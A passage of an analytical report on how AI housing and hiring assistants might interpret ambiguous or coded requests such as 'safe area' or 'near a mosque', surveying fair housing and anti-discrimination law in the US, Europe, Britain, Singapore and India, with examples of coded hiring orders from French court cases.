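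| Race and ethnicity | "desirable neighborhood" | "white family home", "no Irish" | Home designs with an ethnic character | "asian homes to rent in Seattle" |
| Disability | "wheelchair ramp", "fourth-floor walk-up" | "no wheelchairs" | A ground-floor bedroom "because I use a wheelchair" | "homes away from crazy people" |

HUD and Zillow set much the same limits, but for different kinds of speech. The memorandum covers published advertisements, and a footnote excludes liability for other discriminatory statements from its scope. It is therefore some help to an operator whose chatbot writes advertisements, but much less to one whose chatbot talks to renters. Zillow's rules cover both the user's question and the assistant's answer.

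Zillow's labels also measure the risk of breaking the law, not whether the user is prejudiced. "Recommend real estate agents who look like me" gets a failing label, although a Black buyer might ask for this because white agents have treated her badly. "Homes for a young professional with lakeview" gets one too, although the user may only be describing himself, and the Fair Housing Act does not protect age. Operators that used these labels to infer what users mean would misjudge many users.

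### Is the memorandum still in force?

The memorandum never had the force of law. Oregon Realtors' *Permissible Advertisements Under the Fair Housing Act* (2024) explains that it was internal guidance for HUD's staff, although HUD was still referring real estate agents to it at the time. By April 2026 HUD had removed it from its website without notice, according to Oregon Realtors' *Fair Housing Compliance After the Guidance Reset* (2026). HUD does not appear to have formally withdrawn it.

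HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) formally withdrew eight other documents, including 2024 guidance on housing advertisements on digital platforms. A second notice in July withdrew 13 more, and *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026) lists them. HUD's general counsel had already disowned those 13, at least in part, in an internal memo, *Fair Housing Guidance Memoranda and Documents* (Woll, 2025). Achtenberg's memorandum is on none of these lists.

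Oregon Realtors says HUD treats the memorandum as "begrudgingly accurate", and advises agents to assume that older restrictions still apply. That advice is sensible because the memorandum applies the same test as courts do under section 804(c), which is what an ordinary reader would understand. Most of its examples would therefore probably hold up without HUD's support.

The 1989 guidelines have less authority. HUD removed them from the federal code on May 1, 1996, according to *Fair Housing Logo Use, Poster & Advertising Rules*, which treats the memorandum as replacing parts of them. The Habitat Group, which advises landlords, notes that HUD said it would keep using them as guidance.

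### "Family-friendly"

Parents usually mean "family-friendly" literally, and many home buyers are parents. Zillow's *Buyers* (2025) puts the share of buying households with children at 36 percent in one part of the report and 43 percent in another.

The protected trait relevant to "family-friendly" is familial status, which in the 1989 guidelines also covers people who are pregnant or obtaining custody of a child. Someone who asks for a family-friendly home usually belongs to the protected class.

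People who want to exclude families tend to use the opposite words, such as "quiet", "mature" or "professional". The director of the San Fernando Valley council told the Los Angeles Times that "quiet professional building" was a gray area because it could suggest that only professionals without children were welcome. A year later Achtenberg accepted "quiet streets". Both views are reasonable, because "quiet" describes how a place sounds, while "professional" describes the people a landlord hopes to attract.

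Who is speaking also matters. A landlord who advertises for "mature" tenants is discouraging families from renting a home he controls. A nurse who works nights and asks for a building with "no kids upstairs" doesn't decide who lives there and probably wants to sleep. An assistant can look for a top-floor apartment with thick walls, which would suit her better than a child-free building with noisy adults. If she turns it down because a child lives across the hall, noise was not her only reason. Older people have another lawful option, because the Act lets qualifying housing for older persons exclude children.

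"Family-friendly" can still be code. A buyer may use it, as others use "safe", to mean a white or wealthy suburb. A landlord who writes "traditional family neighborhood" may be hinting that gay or unmarried couples would not fit in. In both cases, the evidence is usually in the surrounding words. "Family-friendly, with a park" describes a place, but "family-friendly, with families like ours" might refer to race or just to other parents of toddlers.

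A landlord who openly prefers families may turn away childless applicants, who are not a protected class under the federal definition. The memorandum's list of forbidden preferences includes those for adults, couples and singles, but not for families. State laws on marital status may still protect some of the people he turns away.

An assistant can also interpret "family-friendly" too narrowly. Redfin's *One in Five House Hunters Is Willing To Compromise Personal Safety* surveyed people planning to buy a home and found that 59 percent of those with children at home considered highly rated schools a must-have. The other 41 percent would compromise on schools to afford a house, and parents were more likely to insist on enough bedrooms and on indoor and outdoor space. An assistant that ranks areas only by school ratings would misread what many parents want. An assistant that ranks areas by how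 many married couples live there would be judging them by their residents, although the parent asked for a good place to raise a child.

### "Safe area"

"Safe" normally means that people are unlikely to be robbed, burgled or attacked, though a parent may be thinking of traffic and an older person of icy sidewalks. When used as code, it means that few Black people, or sometimes few Latinos or immigrants, live in the area, so the protected traits involved are race, color and national origin.

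HUD's memorandum does not mention "safe", but it accepts "desirable neighborhood", which is much vaguer. HUD's 2026 letter also allows agents to discuss crime if they treat clients consistently. Zillow's annotation guidelines cover the protected traits one by one and have no separate rule for safety.

Most people looking for a home care about safety. In a survey Ipsos conducted for Redfin in May 2025, 78 percent of 1,224 prospective buyers called personal safety a must-have, and 74 percent said the same of a low crime rate. Apartments.com surveyed 20,000 prospective renters in January 2025. *What Renters Want* reports that 52 percent ranked safety and security among their top three considerations, and that 67 percent would drop a home over concerns about crime or safety. These surveys measure what people want, which may differ from what they would type into a chatbot.

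Black and Hispanic families want safety too. The clearest evidence comes from Moving to Opportunity, a federal experiment in the 1990s that helped families leave public housing in high-poverty areas. In four of the experiment's cities, 54 percent of the participating households were Black and 39 percent were Hispanic, according to *Moving to Opportunity*. HUD found that 54.8 percent of applicants gave crime as their main reason for wanting to move, and another 30.8 percent gave it as their second reason. These families were not using "safe" to mean "white", but they were leaving unusually dangerous places, so their answers can't represent all Black and Hispanic home seekers.

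So many people want safety that a request for it is very weak evidence of prejudice. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 buyers want to avoid Black neighbors and always say "safe", and that three-quarters of the other 980 also say it. Then 755 buyers use the word, and 20 of them, or about 2.6 percent, mean it as code. That is barely higher than the 2 percent an assistant would have estimated before hearing the word.

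#### How race affects judgments of crime

Even people who sincerely want to avoid crime may judge an area's crime level partly by its residents' race. In *Black Neighbors, Higher Crime*, Quillian and Pager (2001) examined surveys in which 2,796 people in Chicago (1978), 4,494 in Seattle (1990) and 609 in Baltimore (1994) rated crime in their own neighborhoods. They matched the answers with census data and police crime rates. For Chicago and Seattle, they also used the number of residents who reported being victims of crime.

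They then found that people in Chicago perceived more crime where a larger share of residents were young Black men, even when the recorded crime rate was the same. To compare different factors, the researchers measured the effect in standard deviations, a unit for how widely values are spread. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of young Black men went with a rise of 0.23 standard deviations in perceived crime, compared with 0.09 for the same rise in the crime rate recorded by police (on a logarithmic scale).

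The effect of race was about 0.3 before the researchers accounted for crime rates and incomes, so real differences between neighborhoods explained some of it but not most. To test whether residents were reacting to disorder, the researchers also accounted for noisy neighbors and insults in the street, which reduced the effect by about another 15 percent. Adding trained observers' ratings of litter and broken windows hardly changed it.

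In Seattle, the police crime rate had a slightly larger effect than race (0.076 against 0.057). In Baltimore, the researchers had only the overall share of Black residents, which had a larger effect than any other neighborhood measure. The effect of race almost vanished among Black respondents in Seattle and was probably weaker among Black respondents in Baltimore, but it did not differ in this way in Chicago.

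These surveys are decades old, and Quillian and Pager concede that some unmeasured feature of the neighborhoods could explain part of the result. They also give two reasons they may have underestimated the effect. The white people who most strongly associate Black neighbors with crime may already have moved away, and the respondents were judging places they knew, while a house hunter often has little more than an impression.

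Later research is consistent with this. A follow-up by Quillian and Pager (2007), *Race and Biases in Perceptions of the Risk of Criminal Victimization*, compared people's estimates of their own risk of becoming crime victims with what actually happened. *Strangers, Neighbors, and Race* summarizes the version published in 2010 as showing that people overestimate their risk in places with more minority residents, particularly African Americans. It also proposes that racial stereotypes about crime are less common among people who regularly chat with neighbors of other races.

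This research makes it harder to sort users into innocent and prejudiced. A buyer can sincerely want a low burglary rate and still feel that a Black neighborhood must be dangerous. Asking what she means by "safe" would get a truthful answer but would not correct that impression, while showing her the neighborhood's burglary rate might.

An assistant that relies on residents' reviews will probably repeat the same mistake, because the people in these studies were also residents describing their own neighborhoods. Police figures are better, but they miss crimes that nobody reports. Separate figures for burglary and violence would help, because a buyer worried about her car and one worried about walking home at night need different information.

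The language model may also bring its own associations. Bagalkotkar and colleagues show how a model answered when asked which two Seattle areas families of a given race prefer. For Asian families, the model called both areas safe. For Black families, it praised the culture, parks and schools of the areas it chose but did not mention safety. This is only one answer per group, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

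A user's reaction to the first suggestions is usually better evidence of what they want than the word "safe". If the assistant suggests a mostly Black suburb with little crime, the user might object to the commute, which is an ordinary reason, or might reply "that's not the kind of safe I meant", which suggests they were asking about race.

### "Near a mosque"

People who want to live near a mosque usually want to pray there. Many Muslims attend on Fridays, and some go several times a day. Orthodox Jews do not drive on the Sabbath, so they need a synagogue within walking distance. In *What Renters Want*, 9 percent of prospective renters considered a religious center or place of worship nearby essential, compared with 57 percent for a grocery store.

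"Near a mosque" can mean "among Muslims", and "not near a mosque" can mean "away from Muslims". The protected trait here is religion, and often also national origin or race.

Advice about mentioning places of worship in housing advertisements has been inconsistent. HUD's 1989 guidelines warned that mentioning a synagogue, congregation or parish could indicate a religious preference. In the Los Angeles Times article, the fair housing council's director argued that "walking distance to a church or temple" might suggest the seller wanted only people who attended services. Steve Ellis of California's real estate department saw nothing wrong with telling buyers that a home was two blocks from a church, and thought they would want to know.

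The 1995 memorandum is closer to Ellis's view. It allows ads to mention an apartment complex's chapel because describing a facility does not, on its face, express a preference for the people likely to use it. It doesn't mention places of worship down the street, but it would be odd to allow ads to mention a chapel inside the complex and not one across the road. But *Avoiding discrimination in advertising*, from the California trade publication firsttuesday Journal, lists "walking distance from the synagogue" as an unlawful preference alongside "Jewish (or Christian) home". That advice fits the 1989 guidelines better than the memorandum.

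Zillow's annotators generally passed requests about being near places of worship, and failed those that favored or disfavored a religious community, such as "Christian-friendly neighborhoods for homebuyers". Bagalkotkar and colleagues call this "a fine balancing act", and for members of a small religion it can be hard to separate wanting to be near a place of worship from wanting to be near the people who use it. A Muslim family may want a mosque, a halal butcher and a weekend school, but also neighbors who celebrate the same holidays. An assistant can meet most of these wishes by listing places, without reporting how many Muslims live in each neighborhood.

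If the family asks outright which suburb has the most Muslims, it is asking about people, but probably without hostility. Choosing areas by religion carries much the same legal risk here as it would for a user who wanted the suburb with the fewest Muslims. Whether a user wants to be near a group or away from it is therefore good evidence of motive, but it does not determine whether an answer is lawful.

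"Not near a mosque" is the most suspicious of these phrases, since the user has picked out one religion's buildings to avoid. It still has innocent explanations, such as Friday traffic, scarce parking or an amplified call to prayer. An assistant could check by asking whether the user would also avoid a large church or a stadium, since someone worried about parking would probably say yes.

HUD's regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act*, prohibits expressing a preference about buyers or renters to agents, employees or "any other persons", so it could cover a landlord who gives an assistant the same instruction about tenants. It does not seem to cover a buyer who dislikes his future neighbors, because he is not expressing a preference about who may buy or rent. A court might not count an AI assistant as a "person", but it would certainly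 count the readers of an advertisement the assistant wrote.

### Ten requests

The readings below are judgments about what the sender most likely wants, assuming the assistant has seen no other messages. They do not settle whether a particular answer would be lawful.

| Request | Sender | Most likely reading | Fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A family-friendly area with a playground" | Buyer | A good place to raise a child | The buyer rejects suitable areas because of the race of the families there |
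| "A quiet building with no kids upstairs" | Renter | Less noise | The renter turns down a quiet top-floor apartment because children live in the building |
| "Write an ad for a quiet building, ideal for professional couples" | Landlord | An advertisement that would discourage families, perhaps unintentionally | The building lawfully operates as housing for older persons |
| "A safe area near my office" | Buyer | Little crime and a short commute | The buyer sees low crime figures for an area and objects to who lives there |
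| "Somewhere safe, if you know what I mean" | Buyer | Probably a hint about race or class | The buyer explains that a former partner has been stalking her |
| "Good schools and people like us" | Buyer | Neighbors of a similar race, religion or income | "Like us" turns out to mean other parents of toddlers |
| "Walking distance to a synagogue" | Buyer | A home from which the buyer can walk to services | The buyer wants a street with no non-Jewish neighbors |
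| "Mention that the synagogue is a five-minute walk away" | Landlord | A useful fact about the location | The landlord also wants the advertisement to say "perfect for a Jewish family" |
| "A suburb with a strong Muslim community" | Renter | Company, halal shops and shared holidays | The renter wants the list in order to avoid those suburbs |
| "Not near a mosque" | Buyer | Probably a wish to avoid Muslims | The buyer also wants to avoid churches and stadiums because of the traffic |

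## How does the law differ between states and countries?

Housing laws protect different traits in different places. They also differ on whether they cover unintended harm and people who ask someone else to discriminate. A landlord in Houston may generally turn away a renter paying with a government housing voucher, but a landlord in New York City may not. In Singapore, the government limits the share of public apartments in each block that an ethnic group may hold. An assistant that had learned only the Fair Housing Act would miss voucher discrimination in New York City and mistake a lawful sale under Singapore's limits for illegal discrimination.

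### Traits that American states and cities add

The Fair Housing Act protects seven traits, and states and cities can protect more. New York City's human rights code covers about 20, including age, marital status, immigration status, height, weight and "any lawful source of income". Some, such as caregiver status, apply to employment rather than housing. Pro Bono Net also lists occupation as a trait that landlords and sellers in the city may not use to discriminate.

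These additions change what a phrase can mean legally. "Ideal for young professionals" poses little problem under the federal act, which does not protect age or occupation. New York protects both, and a landlord there who uses the phrase in an advertisement is expressing a preference about them.

Source of income is the most important addition for renters. The city's definition includes child support, alimony, Social Security, public assistance and vouchers from Section 8, the federal program that pays most of the rent for some low-income tenants. About 123,000 households in the city use Section 8 (Brand, 2026, *New York's highest court upholds key protection for low-income renters*). The city's Commission on Human Rights says it receives more complaints about source of income than about anything else, and regards such bias as a proxy for bias against particular races or families with children.

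A Houston landlord who refuses housing vouchers to keep out Black tenants is breaking federal law, but the tenants have to prove that race was the reason. In New York City, tenants only have to prove that the landlord refused the voucher.

Landlords have developed code for this as well. The Habitat Group's list of advertising phrases that point to discrimination in New York includes "no payment programs" and a statement that an apartment "has not yet been approved for any vouchers/subsidies". The second phrase reads like an administrative fact, so an assistant asked to polish the advertisement might well keep it.

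New York's protections for Section 8 tenants were in doubt for most of 2026. New York City passed its law in 2008 (New York City Council, *L.L. 2008/010*), and the state followed in 2019. On March 5, 2026, a state appeals court ruled for an Ithaca landlord who had refused Section 8 tenants. The program requires inspections, and the landlord argued that being forced to take part meant being forced to accept warrantless searches. The landlord's lawyer expected the decision to affect similar laws in at least 19 states and more than 130 municipalities (Johnson, *Appellate Division Confirms State Law Mandating Landlord Participation in Section 8*, 2026).

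New York's highest court reversed that decision on November 23. Chief Judge Rowan Wilson called the landlords' theory "extraordinary and unprecedented", Brand reports. The appeals court had found the state law's protection of voucher holders unconstitutional on its face, according to PRRAC (2026), a civil rights research group, so the reversal restores that protection for all of them. City Limits' *Landlords Aim To Further Dent Protections for Housing Voucher Holders* (2026) reported in August that landlords had begun a separate challenge to the city's own law. That challenge will probably be harder to win now.

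The federal government also tried to discourage states from enforcing the extra protections. In September 2025, HUD threatened to cut off state agencies that enforced rules on sexual orientation, gender identity, language, criminal records and source of income, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Joins Coalition Challenging Trump Administration's Attack*. A group of states sued, arguing that the Fair Housing Act sets minimum protections that states can exceed, according to Orrick's (2026) summary of the complaint. HUD backed down, confirming that the 2025 guidance was no longer in effect and that it would not bring the conditions back, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Full Victory in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026).

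### States that still pursue unintended harm

Many states are not following HUD's retreat from disparate impact. The National Apartment Association tells landlords that state and local laws typically recognize such claims and that courts may find them unaffected by the federal changes. On September 17, 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including California, New York, Illinois and Washington, said in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that they would keep enforcing the law against both intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impact. The guidance creates no new duties, but operators can use it to see which states are likely to act where HUD will not.

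New Jersey did not sign, but it has binding rules of its own. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on December 15, 2025. In housing cases, they are harder on defendants than HUD's test, which requires the plaintiff to show that a less discriminatory practice would suffice. New Jersey requires the defendant to prove that no such practice exists.

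If a listing site's chatbot judged safety by police reports, the site itself would therefore have to rule out fairer measures, such as street-level figures for violent crime. Under the rules, it could do so by explaining which options it considered and why it chose the one it did, so a company that considered no alternatives would have little to present.

Residents of the neighborhoods an AI assistant left out would have to prove the disparity with data. Speculation doesn't count under the rules, and anecdotes are not enough on their own. Several thousand logged answers to the same question would probably count as data, though three screenshots would not. People can also challenge a policy before it harms anyone, once the business has approved or announced it.

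Several provisions bear directly on what an assistant tells people:

- Brokers and landlords are "encouraged" to keep stereotypes about the residents of particular localities out of their advertising. This is advice, not a prohibition.
- Providing information about a real estate transaction, or refusing to provide it, can be a practice with a disparate impact. A broker's chatbot that declined every question mentioning a synagogue could therefore create a legal problem while trying to avoid one.
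- If a minimum-income rule has a disparate impact, the landlord can justify it only by applying it to the tenant's own share of the rent. Suppose the rent is $2,000, a voucher pays $1,500 and the landlord wants income of three times the rent. The tenant needs $1,500 a month, not $6,000, and a leasing chatbot that gives the higher figure is turning away someone who qualifies.
- A building with only electronic entry may have a disparate impact on Jews who do not use electricity on the Sabbath. A renter who asks for a door with an ordinary key may be asking for religious reasons without saying so.

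In New Jersey, a business cannot avoid liability for an automated tool by blaming its supplier. Anyone who uses such a tool may be liable for its disparate impact even after taking reasonable steps to prevent it, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog. NCJAR, a New Jersey association of real estate agents, tells members that the state's separate guidance on algorithmic discrimination covers property recommendations. It is much less clear whether the rules apply to a general-purpose assistant whose developer is neither a broker nor a landlord.

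### Illinois and the zip code

Under an Illinois law in effect since January 1, 2026, employers commit a civil rights violation if they use AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees, or if they use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes (LegiScan, *IL HB3773*). The law also requires employers to disclose their use of AI to employees. According to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), the state published draft rules on these disclosures in May and withdrew them within weeks, but the law remains in force.

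Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant to rank applicants and to prefer "people who live nearby". The assistant can do this by sorting applicants by zip code, which in a segregated city may remove most Black applicants. The recruiter may only want staff who can get to work by six in the morning. It is unclear whether this counts as using zip codes "as a proxy", since the phrase could refer to the employer's purpose or to the result. The ban on discriminatory effects would cover some of the same cases.

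An operator could follow this law fairly easily by keeping addresses out of the ranking and asking every applicant about the early shift. Nothing similar would work in housing, because the user is asking about location. A housing assistant has to use zip codes or something like them, and can only be careful about what else it associates with them.

### When the instruction itself is unlawful

The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 requires member states to ban racial and ethnic discrimination in the supply of goods and services to the public, including housing. Under Article 2(4), an instruction to discriminate on these grounds "shall be deemed to be discrimination". A landlord who tells a rental agency to send no Roma applicants has therefore discriminated, whether or not the agency obeys.

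American law also covers some of this conduct, because HUD's regulation bars landlords from expressing such preferences to their agents. The European rule is broader because it does not depend on how a listener would understand a statement, but it covers fewer traits. The directive does not cover religion, and the EU's separate law on religious discrimination applies only to employment. Whether a landlord may reject Muslim tenants therefore depends on national law, which varies, unless religion is a proxy for ethnic origin. Germany's equal treatment act, as passed in 2006, generally applied its ban on religious discrimination in renting only to landlords with more than 50 homes.

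The directive also protects people harmed by discrimination against their neighbors. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), an electricity company had mounted its meters about six meters up in a mostly Roma district, where nobody could read them, and at eye level elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained, and the EU's Court of Justice held that she could rely on the directive because she had suffered from a measure aimed at the people around her. By the same reasoning, everyone in a district could have grounds to complain if an assistant called it unsafe because Roma live there.

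Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers more traits and goes into more detail. Section 111 prohibits instructing, causing or inducing another person to discriminate unlawfully. The person instructed can sue if they suffered for it, and so can the intended victim. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can also bring a case. None of them has to show that the discrimination took place, so a person who gave an assistant such an instruction would still be in breach if the assistant refused.

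But section 111 applies only if the person giving the instruction is in a position to discriminate unlawfully against the person receiving it, as an employer is with an employee. It plainly covers a property company that tells its lettings manager to avoid Pakistani tenants. It probably does not cover a landlord who types the same words into ChatGPT, because software is not a person and the landlord has no such relationship with OpenAI. It is even less likely to cover a home buyer who wants no Pakistani neighbors, since the buyer is not asking anyone to deny Pakistani people housing.

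Section 112, which forbids *knowingly* helping someone to discriminate, may matter more to operators. A company whose assistant wrote a "no Pakistanis" advertisement would have helped, so the argument would be about whether it knew. The company would have trouble denying that it knew if its own filter had recognized the request and let it through, but it would have a good defense if the request was in code that nobody recognized.

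British law also avoids some of the difficulty that American law has with a machine's intent. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people of pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council had meant only to help pensioners. If an assistant suggested different suburbs to a British user because of her stated race, she would not have to prove that anyone meant to harm her. The Equality Act also counts racial segregation as less favorable treatment in itself, so it would be hard to defend sending Black and white users to different areas even if the areas were equally good.

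### Children and benefits in England and Ontario

In England, the Equality Act's rules on renting and selling homes do little for families with children, because they exclude age and do not mention having children. Renters on benefits had to argue that policies against them indirectly discriminated against groups the Act does protect. In 2020 a county court judge in York held that a letting agent's "No DSS" policy (no benefit claimants) was unlawful because it disproportionately affected women and disabled people.

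Since May 1, 2026, the Renters' Rights Act 2025 has directly protected people with children and people who claim benefits in England's private rented sector. Landlords and people acting for them may not stop someone from inquiring about a home, viewing it or renting it because a child would live there or visit, or because the person claims benefits. They also may not adopt a practice designed to make such people less likely to rent. Local councils can impose penalties of up to £7,000.

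Under the act, a landlord who excludes children can try to show that this is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as preventing overcrowding in a small room in a shared house. The act also exempts businesses that only publish advertisements or put landlords and renters in touch, which would normally include a listing site. A chatbot that answers renters' questions for a landlord and decides who gets a viewing does more than that, so its operator may not qualify for the exemption.

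Ontario's Human Rights Code has long barred housing discrimination based on family status or the receipt of public assistance. It also covers race, creed, age, citizenship and other traits. The Ontario Human Rights Commission warns landlords about phrases such as "adult building", and says a warning about poor soundproofing may hint that children are unwelcome.

The soundproofing example is hard because thin walls are a fact about a building, and a renter with a newborn would want to know about them. Achtenberg's memorandum would presumably allow the remark, since it describes the property. The Ontario commission, however, is reacting to how landlords have used such remarks. The commission's policies are not law, but the province's human rights tribunal must consider them if either side asks, so an assistant that writes advertisements for Toronto should not simply apply the American test.

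### Singapore and India

An assistant trained on American rules would object to lawful sales in Singapore and fail to notice discrimination in India.

More than three-quarters of Singapore's residents live in apartments built by a public body, the Housing and Development Board. Since 1989 the government has set ethnic quotas for these apartments to prevent segregation. Under the limits set in 2010, Malay households may hold up to 25 percent of a block and 22 percent of a neighborhood. The limits are 87 and 84 percent for Chinese households, and 15 and 12 percent for Indian and other households. Once a group has reached its limit, its members can buy only from sellers in the same group.

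Singapore limits each ethnic group's share of the homes in a public housing block. The answer to a Malay buyer who asks, "Can I buy in this block?" therefore depends on ethnicity, and an assistant that refused to discuss ethnicity would waste the buyer's time. An Indian seller in a block that has reached its Chinese limit needs to know that Chinese buyers are excluded, which can lower the price. American law treats such ethnic limits as unlawful even when the aim is integration. In 1988 a federal appeals court struck down the racial quotas that Starrett City, a large housing complex in Brooklyn, had used to keep white tenants from leaving.

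Singapore's ethnic housing quotas do not make every mention of ethnicity legitimate. No Singaporean rule requires a buyer to seek "a block with as few Indians as possible." An assistant can tell buyers whether the law allows a purchase without helping them avoid people of a particular ethnicity.

Rental advertisements in India often say "vegetarian only," a condition that can exclude a larger share of Muslims than of Hindus. A Pew Research Center survey published in 2021 found that 44 percent of India's Hindus and 8 percent of its Muslims called themselves vegetarian. If those national figures held for applicants, the condition would exclude 92 of every 100 Muslims and 56 of every 100 Hindus. Many Indians associate vegetarianism with higher castes, so the phrase can also discourage Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste order. A classifier trained on American examples could miss these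 effects because the phrase looks like a remark about food, much like the "kosher meals available" that HUD's memorandum accepts.

Many landlords who ask for vegetarian tenants mean it literally. A Jain widow who lets a room and shares her kitchen may sincerely object to meat in her pans. A landlord who lives in another city has a less obvious reason to care what a tenant cooks.

Indian law does little to separate these cases. The constitution forbids religious discrimination by the state, but its guarantee of equal access to shops, restaurants and wells does not mention private homes. India has no general statute against discrimination by private landlords. In *Zoroastrian Co-operative Housing Society v District Registrar* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld a housing society's rule that only Parsis, a small religious community, could be members. The law does offer some protection against caste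 discrimination, since a 1955 act makes it a crime to keep someone from living in any area on the ground of "untouchability". But a tenant would have to show that this was why they were refused, which is difficult when the landlord's rule is about food.

### One advertisement in four cities

Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to write an ad for an apartment "in a quiet adult building, ideal for working professionals." The legal status of each phrase differs between states and countries, assuming no special exemption applies.

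| City | "Adult building" | "Ideal for working professionals" |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | Unlawful, because it suggests a preference against families with children | Probably lawful, although it may put off disabled people who cannot work |
| New York City | Unlawful under federal and city law | Risky, because the city protects source of income and occupation |
| Manchester | Probably unlawful since May 2026, unless the landlord can justify excluding children | Unlawful if the landlord uses it to discourage benefit claimants |
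| Mumbai | No general law against it | No general law against it |

The landlord's words and likely motives are the same in every row, but a lawyer would advise him differently in each city. However, an advertisement that mentioned thick walls, a desk and fast internet would be acceptable in all four cities, because it describes the apartment and lets readers decide whether it suits them.

### Which law should an assistant follow?

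An operator could apply the strictest rule everywhere. It would then need only one set of rules and would rarely break a local law by being too permissive. But no single rule is the strictest everywhere. A rule against using ethnicity is strict in Brooklyn but gives useless answers in Singapore. Even within the United States, the assistant would mislead people. It would falsely tell a Houston landlord who asked about vouchers that he must accept them. A 68-year-old looking for a retirement community might get a lecture on age discrimination, although federal law expressly allows such communities. The assistant would also refuse more legitimate requests each time any city protected another trait.

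Following the law of the property's location, as a careful local agent does, avoids these errors. This works well for a landlord's chatbot that serves one building, but poorly for a couple choosing between New York and New Jersey, who have not picked a location and may be asking the assistant to pick one. The law also changes faster than models do. An assistant that learned New York's law from news in the spring of 2026 could have told landlords they could refuse Section 8 vouchers, and that advice would have been wrong by late November.

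A more serious objection to relying on location alone is that the assistant would protect people less where the law is weaker. It would decline to write "no Muslims" for a landlord in New Jersey but write it for one in Mumbai. No law in Mumbai requires the landlord to exclude Muslims or a company to help, so respect for local law would be a weak defense for an operator to offer.

A third design combines a fixed minimum with local additions. Wherever the home was, the assistant would never choose, describe or advertise it by race, ethnicity, religion, caste or disability to exclude people. It would also apply local protections, such as those for source of income in New York or benefit status in England. Existing laws have the same structure. The Fair Housing Act lets states add protected traits, and the Race Equality Directive lets member states give people more protection than it requires.

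This is the best of the three designs for an assistant that serves many places, but it has faults. Someone has to choose the minimum, and the American list is unsuitable because it omits caste and includes familial status, which many countries do not protect in housing. Any minimum will also sometimes forbid what local law allows. For example, an assistant following this design would refuse to draft the Parsi society's membership rule, which India's highest court has upheld. The design must let local rules remove protections as well as add them, because Singapore's quotas conflict with a flat ban on using ethnicity. A narrow exception could cover the quotas by letting the assistant use a protected trait to explain who is legally eligible for a home, but not to satisfy a preference about neighbors.

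The local additions would take the most work to maintain. More than 130 American municipalities have source-of-income laws, and a dated table that lawyers can correct would be a safer place to keep them than a model's memory. The table would still contain mistakes, which would do the most damage when the assistant writes an advertisement or screens an applicant, since a missing local rule can then keep someone from getting a home. When a user has only asked for a quiet street near a park, most of the table is irrelevant, and the assistant can answer from the minimum without asking which city's law applies.

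## What changes when a landlord, employer or advertiser makes the request?

A home seeker's preference mostly affects where one household looks, while a landlord or employer can shut other people out. When a buyer avoids a street because Muslims live there, anyone else can still buy a house on it. But if the owner of a 40-apartment building tells a leasing chatbot to discourage Muslims, he keeps them out of 40 homes, and they may never learn why.

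Seekers' preferences can still do harm when many people share them. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling used a simple model to show that neighborhoods can become sharply segregated even if every household would accept a mixed one. But a buyer can have private reasons for liking a street, whereas a landlord is supposed to choose tenants by what the tenancy requires. An assistant can therefore reasonably ask a landlord why he wants a "mature" tenant, though it would be intrusive to ask a buyer why they want a "quiet" street.

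A prejudiced buyer who asks an assistant for a "safe area" may be hiding his motive from the assistant, but landlords and employers also use code to hide requests from outsiders. A factory manager who asks a staffing agency for "hockey players" expects the agency to understand, and wants to hide the order from inspectors, courts and rejected applicants. The best records of such codes come from temporary staffing, where several orders have ended up in court.

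### Codes between clients and staffing agencies

In July 2000, a manager at Districom, a French promotions company owned by the staffing group Adecco, sent Adecco a fax about hiring hostesses to demonstrate hair products in supermarkets for the cosmetics company Garnier. The manager asked for women aged 18 to 22, no larger than a French size 40, and "BBR". The letters stood for *bleu, blanc, rouge*, the colors of the French flag, and recruiters used them to mean white.

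A Districom employee who had lost her job exposed the order in April 2001 by sending copies of the company's documents to the campaign group SOS Racisme. A Paris court acquitted Garnier, Adecco and Districom in June 2006, according to Expatica's *L'Oreal subsidiary cleared of 'racist' hiring tactics* (2006). An appeal court convicted all three in July 2007 and fined each €30,000. The manager behind the fax received a three-month suspended sentence.

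She had told the court that "BBR" referred mainly to speaking good French. The judges did not believe her, because the job profile already asked for good spoken French and the letters would have added nothing. They also considered that two of the 39 hostesses recruited for one round of demonstrations had names that sounded non-European, compared with nearly half in another campaign. An assistant could use the judges' first point. If an employer has already listed the skills a job needs and then adds an unexplained label, the label probably means something else.

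The prosecution could not identify any woman who had lost a job because of the code, so the appeal court could not convict the companies of refusing to hire someone. Instead, it convicted them of attaching a discriminatory condition to a job offer. Dalloz's *Conditions de la requalification* (2009) explains that France's highest court accepted that reasoning in June 2009. The highest court still set aside the judgment, because the appeal court had not checked whether SOS Racisme was entitled to join the case. This kind of offense would suit requests to AI assistants well, since the typed instruction is itself evidence of the condition and the rejected applicants are usually unknown.

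Adecco also faced a complaint about one of its Paris branches. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French discrimination suit calls égalité into question* summarizes allegations that hotels, restaurants, department stores and the Foreign Ministry had refused Black workers for their most visible jobs, and that Disneyland Resort Paris had limited how many it would take. Adecco said it had introduced a policy against racial discrimination in 2000. In March 2024, more than twenty years after the events, a Paris court fined the company €50,000 because the branch had marked Black workers' files with the code "PR4".

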